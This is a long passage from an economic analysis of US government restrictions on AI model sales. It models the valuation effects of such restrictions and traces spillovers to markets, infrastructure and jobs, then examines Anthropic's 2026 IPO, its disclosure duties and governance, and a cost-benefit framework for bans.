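A restriction can hurt people who have never used the model, because many companies have invested expecting AI revenue to grow. If investors came to expect less revenue from models, AI companies would be worth less. The cloud companies that run the models might then borrow and build less, which would reduce orders for chips, power equipment and construction. Output and employment would fall, and households that own shares would feel poorer and spend less.

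The damage would reach the wider economy only if it passed through all of these steps, and most restrictions would probably have little effect beyond the first step.

### From lost revenue to share prices

A company's value depends on the profits that investors expect over many years, so a closure of a few weeks should hardly change it. A restriction that permanently destroys part of the business is another matter, and even a small yearly chance of one can lower the value today. A simple formula shows by how much:

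**Value = D / (r − g + hL(1 + g))**

D is the profit the company can pay its owners over the next year. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors demand for holding the shares, and g is the yearly growth in profit. The chance of a restriction in any given year is h, and L is the share of the company's value that a restriction would permanently destroy.

Someone who buys the company today receives D after a year and then owns a company whose value has grown by g, minus an expected loss of hL. For the purchase to return r, D + (1 − hL)(1 + g) × value must equal (1 + r) × value, which rearranges to the formula.

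Suppose r is 10 per cent and g is 6 per cent. With no risk of a restriction, the company is worth D / 0.04, or 25D. If h is 5 per cent and L is 40 per cent, the denominator rises to 0.0612. The company's value then falls by 35 per cent, to about 16D, before any government has restricted anything.

Fast-growing companies lose more because more of their value comes from profits far in the future. With growth of 8 per cent and the other assumptions unchanged, the same risk cuts the value by about half, from 50D to 24D. With growth of 3 per cent, it cuts the value by less than a quarter.

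For a short closure, L is close to zero. A company that lost all its profit for 18 days would lose about 5 per cent of D, which is 0.2 per cent of a value of 25D. Even with a 5 per cent chance of such a closure every year, the company would be worth 24.9D. The earlier estimate of $115 million for the June 2026 order is an even smaller share, about 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's valuation the month before.

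A short closure could do more damage by changing what investors expect than through lost profit. If it persuaded them that the yearly chance of a severe restriction was 6 per cent instead of 5, the company's value would fall by a further 6.5 per cent, about 20 times the profit lost during the closure.

These percentages are assumptions, and nobody has a good estimate of h or L for a real company. The formula also suits a mature business better than Anthropic, whose value depends on profits it has yet to earn.

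A fall in AI shares would lower the wider market in proportion to their weight in stock indexes. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* put AI stocks at roughly 44 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 2025. American shares make up about 64 per cent of the MSCI Global index, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Progress and peril* (2026). A 20 per cent fall in AI shares would therefore lower the S&P 500 by about 9 per cent. It would lower the global index by nearly 6 per cent if AI companies have the same weight in its American part.

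A restriction on model sales might not lower all those shares by 20 per cent, though, because Google and Microsoft depend on such sales much less than a company that sells little else. But share prices are high enough to be vulnerable to bad news. The Bank of England's *Opening remarks* (2026) on its July stability report noted that American shares were still expensive relative to earnings. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists big revenue disappointments at AI developers among the events that could set off a fall.

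### Borrowing and building

The five largest hyperscalers, the technology companies that build data centres on the biggest scale, are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. The BIS finds that this spending is growing faster than their earnings and spare cash, so some have borrowed to pay for it. Their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Georgieva writes that their share of new investment-grade bonds, which are relatively safe, rose from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent within two years.

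The hyperscalers could probably keep building through a moderate fall in share prices, because they entered the boom with plenty of cash and a lower share price doesn't take any of it away. According to a January 2026 BIS paper, the risks to the economy and financial stability are moderate, but the boom depends on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. Hyperscalers may also be building partly because each expects only a few companies to dominate the market. If so, a restriction on one seller could encourage its competitors to build more.

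Smaller companies have less protection. In mid-October 2026, worries about borrowing costs and the profitability of AI developers pushed down chip shares and the bonds of companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Two Australian data-centre companies suspended plans to list on the stock market (凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report on the IMF's annual meetings). No government had restricted a model that week, so doubts alone can evidently tighten financing for weaker companies.

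Many hyperscalers also lease data centres from other companies under long contracts with exit clauses. If a hyperscaler ended a lease early, the data centre's owner and its lenders could bear much of the loss. The lenders include private credit funds, which lend to companies directly rather than through banks. Direct lending funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios, according to the BIS.

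Circular financing can spread the damage further. A long ban on Claude, for example, would threaten both the value of Google's stake in Anthropic and the income Google earns from hosting the company. The BIS adds that companies typically disclose little about the terms of such deals, so lenders might not know how exposed they were until a borrower got into trouble.

### Chips, power and construction

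American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures cited in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). 凤凰网 cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That averages about 3.6 per cent of the country's output each year.

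For now, suppliers could easily absorb a few cancelled orders because advanced chips, electricity and grid equipment are all scarce. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter (Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). If one AI developer cancelled a chip order, another would probably take the chips. Suppliers would be in trouble only if many customers cut back at the same time. The firms that design and build data centres would be among the first to struggle because their finances are comparatively weak, according to the BIS.

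The shortages also encourage companies to lock in capacity through long contracts, which would make a fall in demand more painful.

A company that delays a data centre can make up part of the loss by buying chips later, when they offer better value. The OECD estimates that computing power per dollar on the most advanced AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year (冯 (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*), so a company that waited a year could get about 50 per cent more computing for the same money. But chips that sit idle during a ban lose value just as quickly, which hurts lenders who accepted them as collateral.

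Much of the damage from cancelled orders would occur in Asia. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth. 凤凰网 reports that this boom was hiding weak consumption in the region.

### Output, jobs and household wealth

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates attribute a large share of its recent growth to AI. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), published in August, puts the share at one third. In November Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026)).

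If AI investment stopped growing, economic growth would fall by less than a third, or less than 1.3 points, because the United States imports much of the equipment. When an American company buys a $10,000 server made abroad, investment rises by $10,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate output. The purchase therefore adds nothing to American output. The economist Menzie Chinn applied this accounting to the third quarter and found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted (Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026)).

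Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly local labour, so the true contribution is above zero. It also leaves out the extra spending by people whose shares have risen. Consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8 per cent in the quarter, and Baker attributes much of this to stock gains. The BIS warns that a crash could reduce spending more than in the past, because the value of American households' shares relative to their income has more than doubled since 2010.

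As a rough guide, suppose households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose on shares. A loss of $1 trillion would then reduce spending by $30 billion a year, or about 0.1 per cent of American output. A restriction would have to lower share prices across much of the market before sales at most shops fell noticeably.

The effect on jobs is harder to estimate. Builders would be the most exposed, but Baker reports that businesses in several parts of the country can't get enough construction workers, so many could probably find other work. But investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that housing investment has dropped in six of the last seven quarters, and blames high mortgage rates. If a market crash made banks cautious, home building might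 not recover in time to employ the people who had been building data centres.

### Official scenarios for a fall in AI shares

Several institutions have estimated what would happen if AI shares fell sharply. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) uses a mild scenario from October 2025. The IMF's October 2026 outlook includes a much worse one in which AI falls short of expectations, American investment falls, shares plunge and Asian exports weaken. *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (The News International, 2026) describes the OECD's December 2026 scenario, which combines a share crash with persistently high energy prices. Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, has modelled a crash together with a pause in data-centre investment.

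| Scenario | Assumed shock | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, mild (IMF) | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | Global growth 0.4 per cent lower |
| IMF, severe (凤凰网) | AI disappoints and investors lose confidence | Up to 1.3 points off global growth in 2028 |
| OECD (The News International) | High energy prices and an AI-driven share crash | 0.7 points off global growth in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
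| Bloomberg (冯) | American shares fall 20 per cent, data-centre investment pauses | World output 1.3 per cent lower in the first year, about $1.6 trillion; American growth almost stops |

None of these scenarios begins with a sales restriction. They estimate the cost of a crash, whatever causes it, and don't show whether a restriction would cause one. The IMF stresses that its severe scenario is not a forecast. Part of the loss in the OECD figures comes from expensive energy, so they don't isolate the effect of AI. Bloomberg's scenario is probably the closest to a very broad restriction, since it includes the pause in building.

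The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A restriction that slowed the boom only a little might therefore leave the economy close to that forecast.

It would also be hard to tell how much of a crash the restriction had caused. The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Each involved a real technological breakthrough and ended in a recession, after investors had put in more money than the returns justified. If AI investors have made the same mistake, a restriction might bring forward a crash that was coming anyway. If they haven't, shares should recover once the restriction ends, unless investors expect another.

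### Four restrictions compared

The table shows how far along the chain the damage from four different restrictions would probably travel.

| Restriction | Value of AI companies | Cloud borrowing and building | Orders for chips, power and construction | Output, jobs and household wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, for weeks | Almost no loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| One company, for a year | Large loss for that company | Less for that company, perhaps more for rivals | Mostly move to rivals | Small loss |
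| Foreign sales only, for years | Moderate loss | Slower, especially abroad | Small loss | Small loss at home |
| All new models, indefinitely | Very large loss | Sharp fall | Sharp fall | Large loss |

The June order restricted two models for weeks. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so 18 days without Fable 5 gave nobody a good reason to cancel one. Anthropic's suppliers don't seem to have lost confidence in the company either, since by November it had about $895 billion of future commitments.

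If a government stopped Anthropic from selling anything for a year, the company could still pay Google and its other suppliers at first. They would lose the new contracts Anthropic would otherwise have signed, but its rivals would need more computing power to serve its former customers and could rent some of the capacity it no longer wanted. The wider economy would lose little as long as investors believed the problem was specific to Anthropic. If they thought OpenAI might be next, they would raise their estimate of h for every AI company, and the damage could spread to the whole industry.

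A permanent ban on foreign sales would leave the American market open. A company that earned 30 per cent of its profit abroad and could replace only half of that profit at home would lose about 15 per cent of its value. Chip orders might fall less than model sales, because foreign customers who switched to open-weight models would still need chips to run them.

Of the four, only an indefinite ban on all new models would probably break every link. Companies could keep selling their existing models, but their profits would stop growing. In the formula, cutting growth from 6 per cent to zero reduces a company's value from 25D to 10D, a fall of 60 per cent. If foreign competitors kept improving and profits shrank by 10 per cent a year, the value would fall to 5D. Cloud companies would have little reason to build data centres for training, although growing use of existing models would still require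 some new ones.

Even then, the economy might keep a good part of AI's long-run benefit. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively (Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026)). Fewer than 10 per cent of individuals use it every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't yet reorganised their work around it, which they could still do with the models already on sale. The loss would be much greater if the largest gains came from future models that can automate research, a possibility the BIS also considers.

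### Gains that offset the losses

If AI companies bought fewer chips and less electricity, other buyers could get them more cheaply. Borrowing might become cheaper too. The interest rate on ten-year American government debt rose by about one percentage point in a year, and Baker reports that most analysts attribute the bulk of this rise to AI spending. Baker doubts this and thinks investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. If most analysts are right, a slowdown in AI investment would help home buyers, as well as businesses outside AI that need loans. These gains would be largest in a gradual slowdown, because a crash would make lenders nervous just when builders and factories needed credit to use the resources that AI companies had freed.

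Lower investment could benefit the AI industry as a whole. The BIS modelled investment as a contest in which companies spend heavily for a chance to dominate the market. In the model, more competition drives up spending, which reduces the industry's total payoff after costs and in bad cases makes it negative. A restriction that applied equally to every company might reduce this waste, though a temporary one probably wouldn't, because companies would keep building to be ready when it ended.

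Rivals gain some of what a restricted seller loses, so an investor who owned shares in both Google and Anthropic would lose less from a ban on Claude than one who owned only Anthropic. The United States as a whole would get no such offset if customers switched to a Chinese model.

A restriction might let some workers keep jobs or get raises they would otherwise have lost to AI. The BIS reports that American industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth but slower employment growth than others. Georgieva cites IMF research in Asia and the Pacific that found employers' demand for workers down by about 10 per cent in the most exposed occupations. But the OECD sees no evidence so far that AI has reduced overall employment, so the gain to workers today would probably be small. A ban on one model would protect hardly any workers, since employers could use another.

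The largest possible benefit of a restriction is preventing a disaster. The OECD estimates that a single serious AI incident, such as a failure in widely used business software or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, could cost the United States between $11 billion and $85 billion (冯). Even the low figure is nearly a hundred times Anthropic's estimated loss from the June order. But the $1.6 trillion loss in Bloomberg's scenario is about 19 times the high figure, so a restriction broad enough to cause a crash would have to prevent something much worse than one such incident to be worthwhile.

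An AI incident could also start a crash by itself. The IMF warns that investors might lose confidence in AI if a complex system went out of control or an attacker used one in a devastating cyberattack. The OECD cites evidence that cyber incidents can lead depositors to withdraw money and banks to lend less, though it considers the question of whether AI incidents would have the same effect unsettled. If they did, a restriction that prevented an incident could protect AI companies' share prices as well as the public.

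## What changes when an AI company is listed on the stock market

A stock market listing changes who bears the loss when a government takes a company's AI model off the market, and how much outsiders know about that loss. It doesn't change how much revenue the company loses. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, five months after the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

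### Anthropic's IPO and its rivals' listings

Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first trade was at $111.50, but the price fell to about $97 within half an hour. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the closing price as $97.17. American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

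News outlets reported different values for Anthropic at the close of its first day of trading. The Associated Press put the figure at roughly $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. Both used the same closing price, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, about 18 billion for the higher figure and 13.4 billion for the lower. The higher count may include employees' options and other claims that could become shares later. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the opening trade briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, which fits the higher count better.

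The shares then fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune. By 4 December they stood at around $120, about 45 per cent above the offer price.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had planned to list on 12 June, the day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). SpaceX's shareholders have less to fear from a sales restriction than Anthropic's do, because SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellite internet. OpenAI has been preparing to list too. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell are working on its offering. For now, outsiders learn about OpenAI's finances mainly from press reports.

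### What Anthropic told investors about the government

Investors can sue a company that leaves an important known risk out of its prospectus. The State of AI says that warning about catastrophe used to do Anthropic little harm and even helped its brand, whereas a risk factor is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy shares. The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages, so Anthropic doesn't necessarily consider a risk likely just because the filing lists it.

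Anthropic warned in its passage on export controls that a future restriction could last longer than the June order or cover more models, according to a summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It also admitted that its compliance measures had not always worked, that it had voluntarily disclosed breaches, and that outsiders had got round its controls. Officials could find that admission useful, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

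Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It said it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also listed the White House's unpublished review framework and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry among its risks.

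Discussing the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", as quoted by Business Standard. It had made a much stronger claim in court, telling Judge Lin that the government's measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. A high estimate of the harm helps a company that is asking a judge to suspend a measure, but not one that is selling shares. Estimates of a restriction's cost that rely on a company's own statements should therefore take into account the audience for those statements.

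### What a listed company must announce, and how fast

Under American law, a listed company may generally stay silent about important news unless a specific rule requires disclosure or its silence would make an earlier statement misleading. One such rule gives it four business days to report certain events, such as the loss of a major contract, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A government order to stop selling a product is not itself one of these events, but some of its consequences could be.

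Nasdaq's stricter rules require listed companies to publish promptly any news that investors would reasonably expect to move the share price. A company that plans to publish such news during trading hours must alert Nasdaq at least ten minutes beforehand, so that the exchange can halt trading if necessary. The SEC also forbids executives to give important news to favoured investors first.

If Anthropic had been listed in June 2026, these rules would probably have changed little about the announcement. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, after the market closed, and Anthropic published a statement that night. Investors would have had the weekend to read it. The four-day deadline, if it applied, would have expired the following Thursday.

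The hours before the letter would have been harder to handle. At 1 p.m., while the market was open, officials demanded by phone that Anthropic withdraw both models within 90 minutes. Executives would have had to decide whether a spoken demand they were resisting counted as news for investors. Amazon knew about the bypass by then, and at least five other companies had called senior officials. Anyone in these organisations who traded Anthropic's shares on what they knew might have broken the law.

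Quieter restrictions could stay hidden for much longer. If officials privately asked a listed company to delay an unannounced model, as they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, investors might never hear about it. The company would have to say something if it had already promised investors a launch date. It would also have to update the risk factors in its regular reports, but a general warning about government action can cover many kinds of requests without revealing any particular one.

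### How investors reacted to the June order

Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly in June 2026, but traders could bet on their value through a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The contract fell 3.7 per cent after the order, to about $1,627 (Malwa, in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*). It had traded above $1,800 in the days after Fable 5's launch. The 3.7 per cent fall implies a price of about $1,690 before the order, so the contract had apparently already lost around 6 per cent from its peak.

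A 3.7 per cent fall in Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion would be about $36 billion, roughly 300 times the revenue the order probably cost. Traders may have been pricing in the chance of worse orders later. Under the assumptions used earlier to value a company at risk of restriction, a rise in the yearly chance of a severe restriction from 5 per cent to about 5.6 per cent would be enough to cause such a fall.

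The contract's price is weak evidence for that conclusion. The open contracts were worth only $8.6 million in total, so a few traders could have moved the price. The contract also gave its holders no claim on Anthropic's profits.

*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a more detailed estimate. The company had made predictions about Anthropic before the order and updated them on 18 June, while the models were still off. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the company saw an 80 per cent chance that the outcome would fall inside it.

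| Forecast | Before the order | On 18 June | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO date, median | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Priced on 18 November |
| IPO date, late end of range | May 2027 | April 2028 | |
| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% | It took place |
| Value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | Known in February 2027 |
| Value 90 days after listing, range | $750 billion to $1.60 trillion | $627 billion to $1.84 trillion | $1.3 trillion or $1.75 trillion on the first day |
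| Return of Fable 5, median | Not asked | 22 July | 1 July |

The order barely changed the middle of these forecasts, but it made the bad outcomes worse. FutureSearch attributes the small rise in the median valuation to SpaceX rather than to the order. SpaceX went public at $1.77 trillion, which raised expectations for every large AI company.

FutureSearch thought the order would delay the IPO mainly through disclosure. Anthropic would have had to describe, for the first time in any prospectus, how the government could switch off its best product. The SEC might have asked more questions about this, and one extra round of questions could have pushed the IPO past Christmas. FutureSearch left its forecast of Anthropic's revenue almost unchanged, partly because the company's fastest-growing product, the coding tool Claude Code, ran on models the order did not cover.

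After Lutnick lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the low end of its valuation range to about $720 billion, recovering three-quarters of the fall. It did not expect a full recovery, because investors now knew that the government could impose such controls.

Anthropic listed earlier than either median date, and its first-day value was higher than either median value. This suggests that the order did no lasting damage to the IPO but doesn't prove it, because the company might have listed even sooner or at a higher price without the order. One outcome also can't show whether 88 or 78 per cent was the better forecast, since a listing by May was likely under both.

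David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted that Anthropic and the government would settle within 48 hours and that "in six weeks it'll happen again" (Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). They took 18 days to settle, and no second order against Anthropic's models is publicly known.

### Who would share the loss

A listing could make officials more reluctant to restrict a model because more voters would lose money. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its IPO shares for individual investors. Pension savers will also own shares through index funds, which have to buy a company's shares once it joins the index they track. Under a rule that took effect in May 2026, Nasdaq can add a very large new company to its main index after 15 trading days, which for Anthropic means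 around 10 December.

For now, savers own little of Anthropic. The 980 million shares in the offering are about 5 to 7 per cent of the total, depending on how the total is counted. If a severe restriction cut the share price by 35 per cent from its early December level, shareholders would lose about $760 billion in total, using the higher count of total shares. Holders of the IPO shares would lose about $41 billion of that, and founders, employees and early investors such as Amazon and Google would bear most of the rest.

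The public's share will grow as these insiders sell. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The listing increased ordinary people's exposure to Anthropic, though some savers were exposed before the IPO. Cape Fear Advisors found one investment fund with a $134 million stake in the company, about 18 per cent of the fund's assets. Others owned a little of Anthropic through their Amazon or Google shares.

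Past experience gives little reason to think that shareholders' losses stop governments from restricting sales. Nvidia was among the world's most widely held companies when the US government restricted its H20 chip. The Commerce Department also kept adding Chinese companies to its control lists for years, even though their American suppliers' shares tended to fall when it did.

An order like the one in June would probably provoke more opposition than those controls, because it would also stop sales to Americans. Customers and shareholders would then both have reason to complain, and many companies would belong to both groups.

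Shareholders could also make a company less willing to hold back a model voluntarily. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts call Anthropic slow and too safe, and angry investors make its quarterly earnings calls unpleasant, even if holding back was the right decision. The same pressure might lead a listed company to fight a government request that a privately held one would have accepted.

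### How a listing could make restriction easier

A listing helps officials mainly by giving them information. Before October 2026, anyone estimating what a ban would cost Anthropic had to rely on leaks and run rates. The prospectus disclosed audited revenue, the size and length of the company's computing contracts, and the share of sales that customers could stop at once. Officials can now work out roughly how long Anthropic could survive a ban, and the company can't easily exaggerate the harm when talking to officials while reassuring its shareholders.

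The IPO also left Anthropic better able to survive a government restriction that stopped its sales. Before the IPO, it could have gone a year without sales and still had about $54 billion left. Another $81 billion from the IPO would carry it through most of a second year, if its computing bills were spread evenly over the period to 2030. Anthropic may have received less than that, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

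A share price could in principle reflect the expected cost of a restriction within minutes, so economists could study Anthropic's shares as the New York Fed researchers studied those of chip suppliers. But the method needs a fairly stable share price, and Anthropic's was volatile in its first weeks of trading. The shares lost 13 per cent in the first half hour and later rose by more than 45 per cent from their low, with no new restriction on the company's models. A fall of 3.7 per cent would be hard to distinguish from such swings.

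Even a clear fall in the company's share price would measure only the losses its shareholders expected. It would leave out customers' losses and the benefit to anyone the restriction protected. It would also include losses offset by gains to rivals' shareholders.

A company that cares about its share price may also give in to the government sooner. In June, Semafor reported that the coming IPO was adding to the pressure on Anthropic as its staff rushed to Washington. Selling shares at a valuation near $1 trillion is hard while a key product is off the market. Within three weeks Anthropic had offered early access to future models and computing power for government research. Lost sales and the wish to get Mythos 5 back to defenders would also have pushed it towards a deal, so it is unclear how much the IPO contributed.

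This last point seems more important than the worry about savers. The government got much of what it wanted from Anthropic and OpenAI through requests and private talks, and a listed company has more to lose from a public fight. A listing may therefore make officials slower to issue a formal ban and make informal pressure more effective.

### Who decides when safety and the share price conflict

People who buy Anthropic's ordinary shares have little power over the company. According to the Form S-1, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

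Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook did not know whether Anthropic's founders would have control, and it gave governance the widest range of possible scores on its investor scorecard. Founder control would make it much easier for Anthropic to accept a loss for the sake of safety.

If Anthropic withheld a finished model for six months and its shares fell by half, ordinary shareholders could sell or complain, but they could not outvote the founders or remove Dario Amodei as chief executive. They would also struggle in court because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law protects directors who strike this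 balance if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision and reach a conclusion that a sensible person could accept.

The same flexibility lets Anthropic choose profit. Customers and other citizens cannot sue it for neglecting its public purpose, because Delaware gives that right only to shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of a listed company or $2 million of its shares. The trust could replace most of the directors if it thought they had become reckless. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it a sound governance body without a particular focus on AI safety. Employees own shares too, so the trust would be weakest as a safeguard if the founders and staff both wanted to sell a model that the trustees wanted to hold back.

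Investors also have influence that doesn't depend on votes. A low share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its computing commitments. It would also make the company's shares less attractive to the engineers it wants to hire.

A few weeks before Anthropic's public filing, Amodei argued in an essay for slowing the development of the most advanced models (PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026)). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out most such steps unless the whole industry takes them. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but it also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that helps to improve itself. Anthropic therefore has good reason to prefer a government rule that binds all its competitors, rather than a voluntary pause or an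 order like the one in June.

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

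Anthropic had in effect already answered in its prospectus, arguing that slowing down would do no good unless its rivals did too. The two sides therefore largely agree about what the company is doing but disagree about whether its rivals' behaviour excuses it. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so their statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for restricting its sales.

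### Could the government take control instead?

Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the company may have overlooked a cheap way for the government to nationalise it. The government's power to take private property for compensation extends to shares. If a company had 100 million identical shares worth $2 each, the government could pay $200 million for all of them, or $102 million for a controlling 51 per cent.

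Anthropic separates control from ownership much more sharply. The trust's special shares and the founders' single share together control the company, but neither class has any claim on its profits. Porcaro argues that the government could seize these shares alone and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to go public. It would probably still have to pay something, because control has value. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, and their claim to compensation might be weak because the prospectus warned them that the trust could act against their financial interests.

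Porcaro concedes that the idea is legally novel and that a court might be sceptical. Shareholders would sue, and engineers could leave. The president might also need approval from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it.

If it worked, the government could direct Anthropic's research and stop its sales to Americans, which export law doesn't cover. But the government would have little reason to try this if it only wanted a model off the market, because in June 2026 it achieved that within hours with a single letter and paid no compensation.

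## When a restriction is worth its cost

The US government paid nothing to take Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, but Anthropic and its customers bore a cost. A restriction is worth its cost if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the benefits people lose.

The expected harm prevented depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is without the restriction, and how likely the restriction is to stop it. The lost benefits are what users lose by working with something worse, plus the seller's lost profit, minus any profit its rivals gain. Investors' losses mostly shouldn't be added to this, because share prices fall when investors expect less profit, and the lost profit is already counted. The exception is a restriction broad enough to start a crash, since people who own no AI shares would lose too.

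### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a new model could help someone shut down a regional power grid, and a government is considering a three-month ban on selling it. An attack would do $50 billion of damage. Without the ban, there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack during the three months. The ban would have only a 50 per cent chance of preventing it, because attackers have other tools. The expected benefit of the ban is $50 billion × 0.02 × 0.5, or $500 million.

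Users would lose $600 million and the seller $300 million, while rivals would gain $100 million. The net cost would be $800 million, which is $300 million more than the ban's benefit. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $800 million | −$300 million |
| The chance of an attack is 4 per cent | $1,000 million | $800 million | +$200 million |
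| The ban has a 90 per cent chance of preventing it | $900 million | $800 million | +$100 million |
| A rival sells the same ability, so the ban has only a 5 per cent chance | $50 million | $800 million | −$750 million |
| Users have good substitutes and lose only $100 million | $500 million | $300 million | +$200 million |
| The harm is $5 trillion, with a chance of 0.1 per cent | $2,500 million | $800 million | +$1,700 million |

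Good substitutes help the case for a ban only if attackers can't use them too.

The last row is the most troublesome because nobody can measure a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true figure is 0.01 per cent, the benefit falls to $250 million and the ban is a mistake again. Two officials who disagree only about this probability could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the ban.

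The sum also leaves out some losses that build more slowly. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, warns in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that other countries' search for alternatives to American models could fragment the AI market and slow growth. He adds that the losses from failing to solve the regulatory problem also compound, whether through cyberattacks or slower productivity growth.

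### Acemoglu and Lensman: adopting slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the choice between using a promising technology now and waiting. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage every year from then on. The damage grows as the technology becomes more capable.

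A sector should switch when:

**Gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck**

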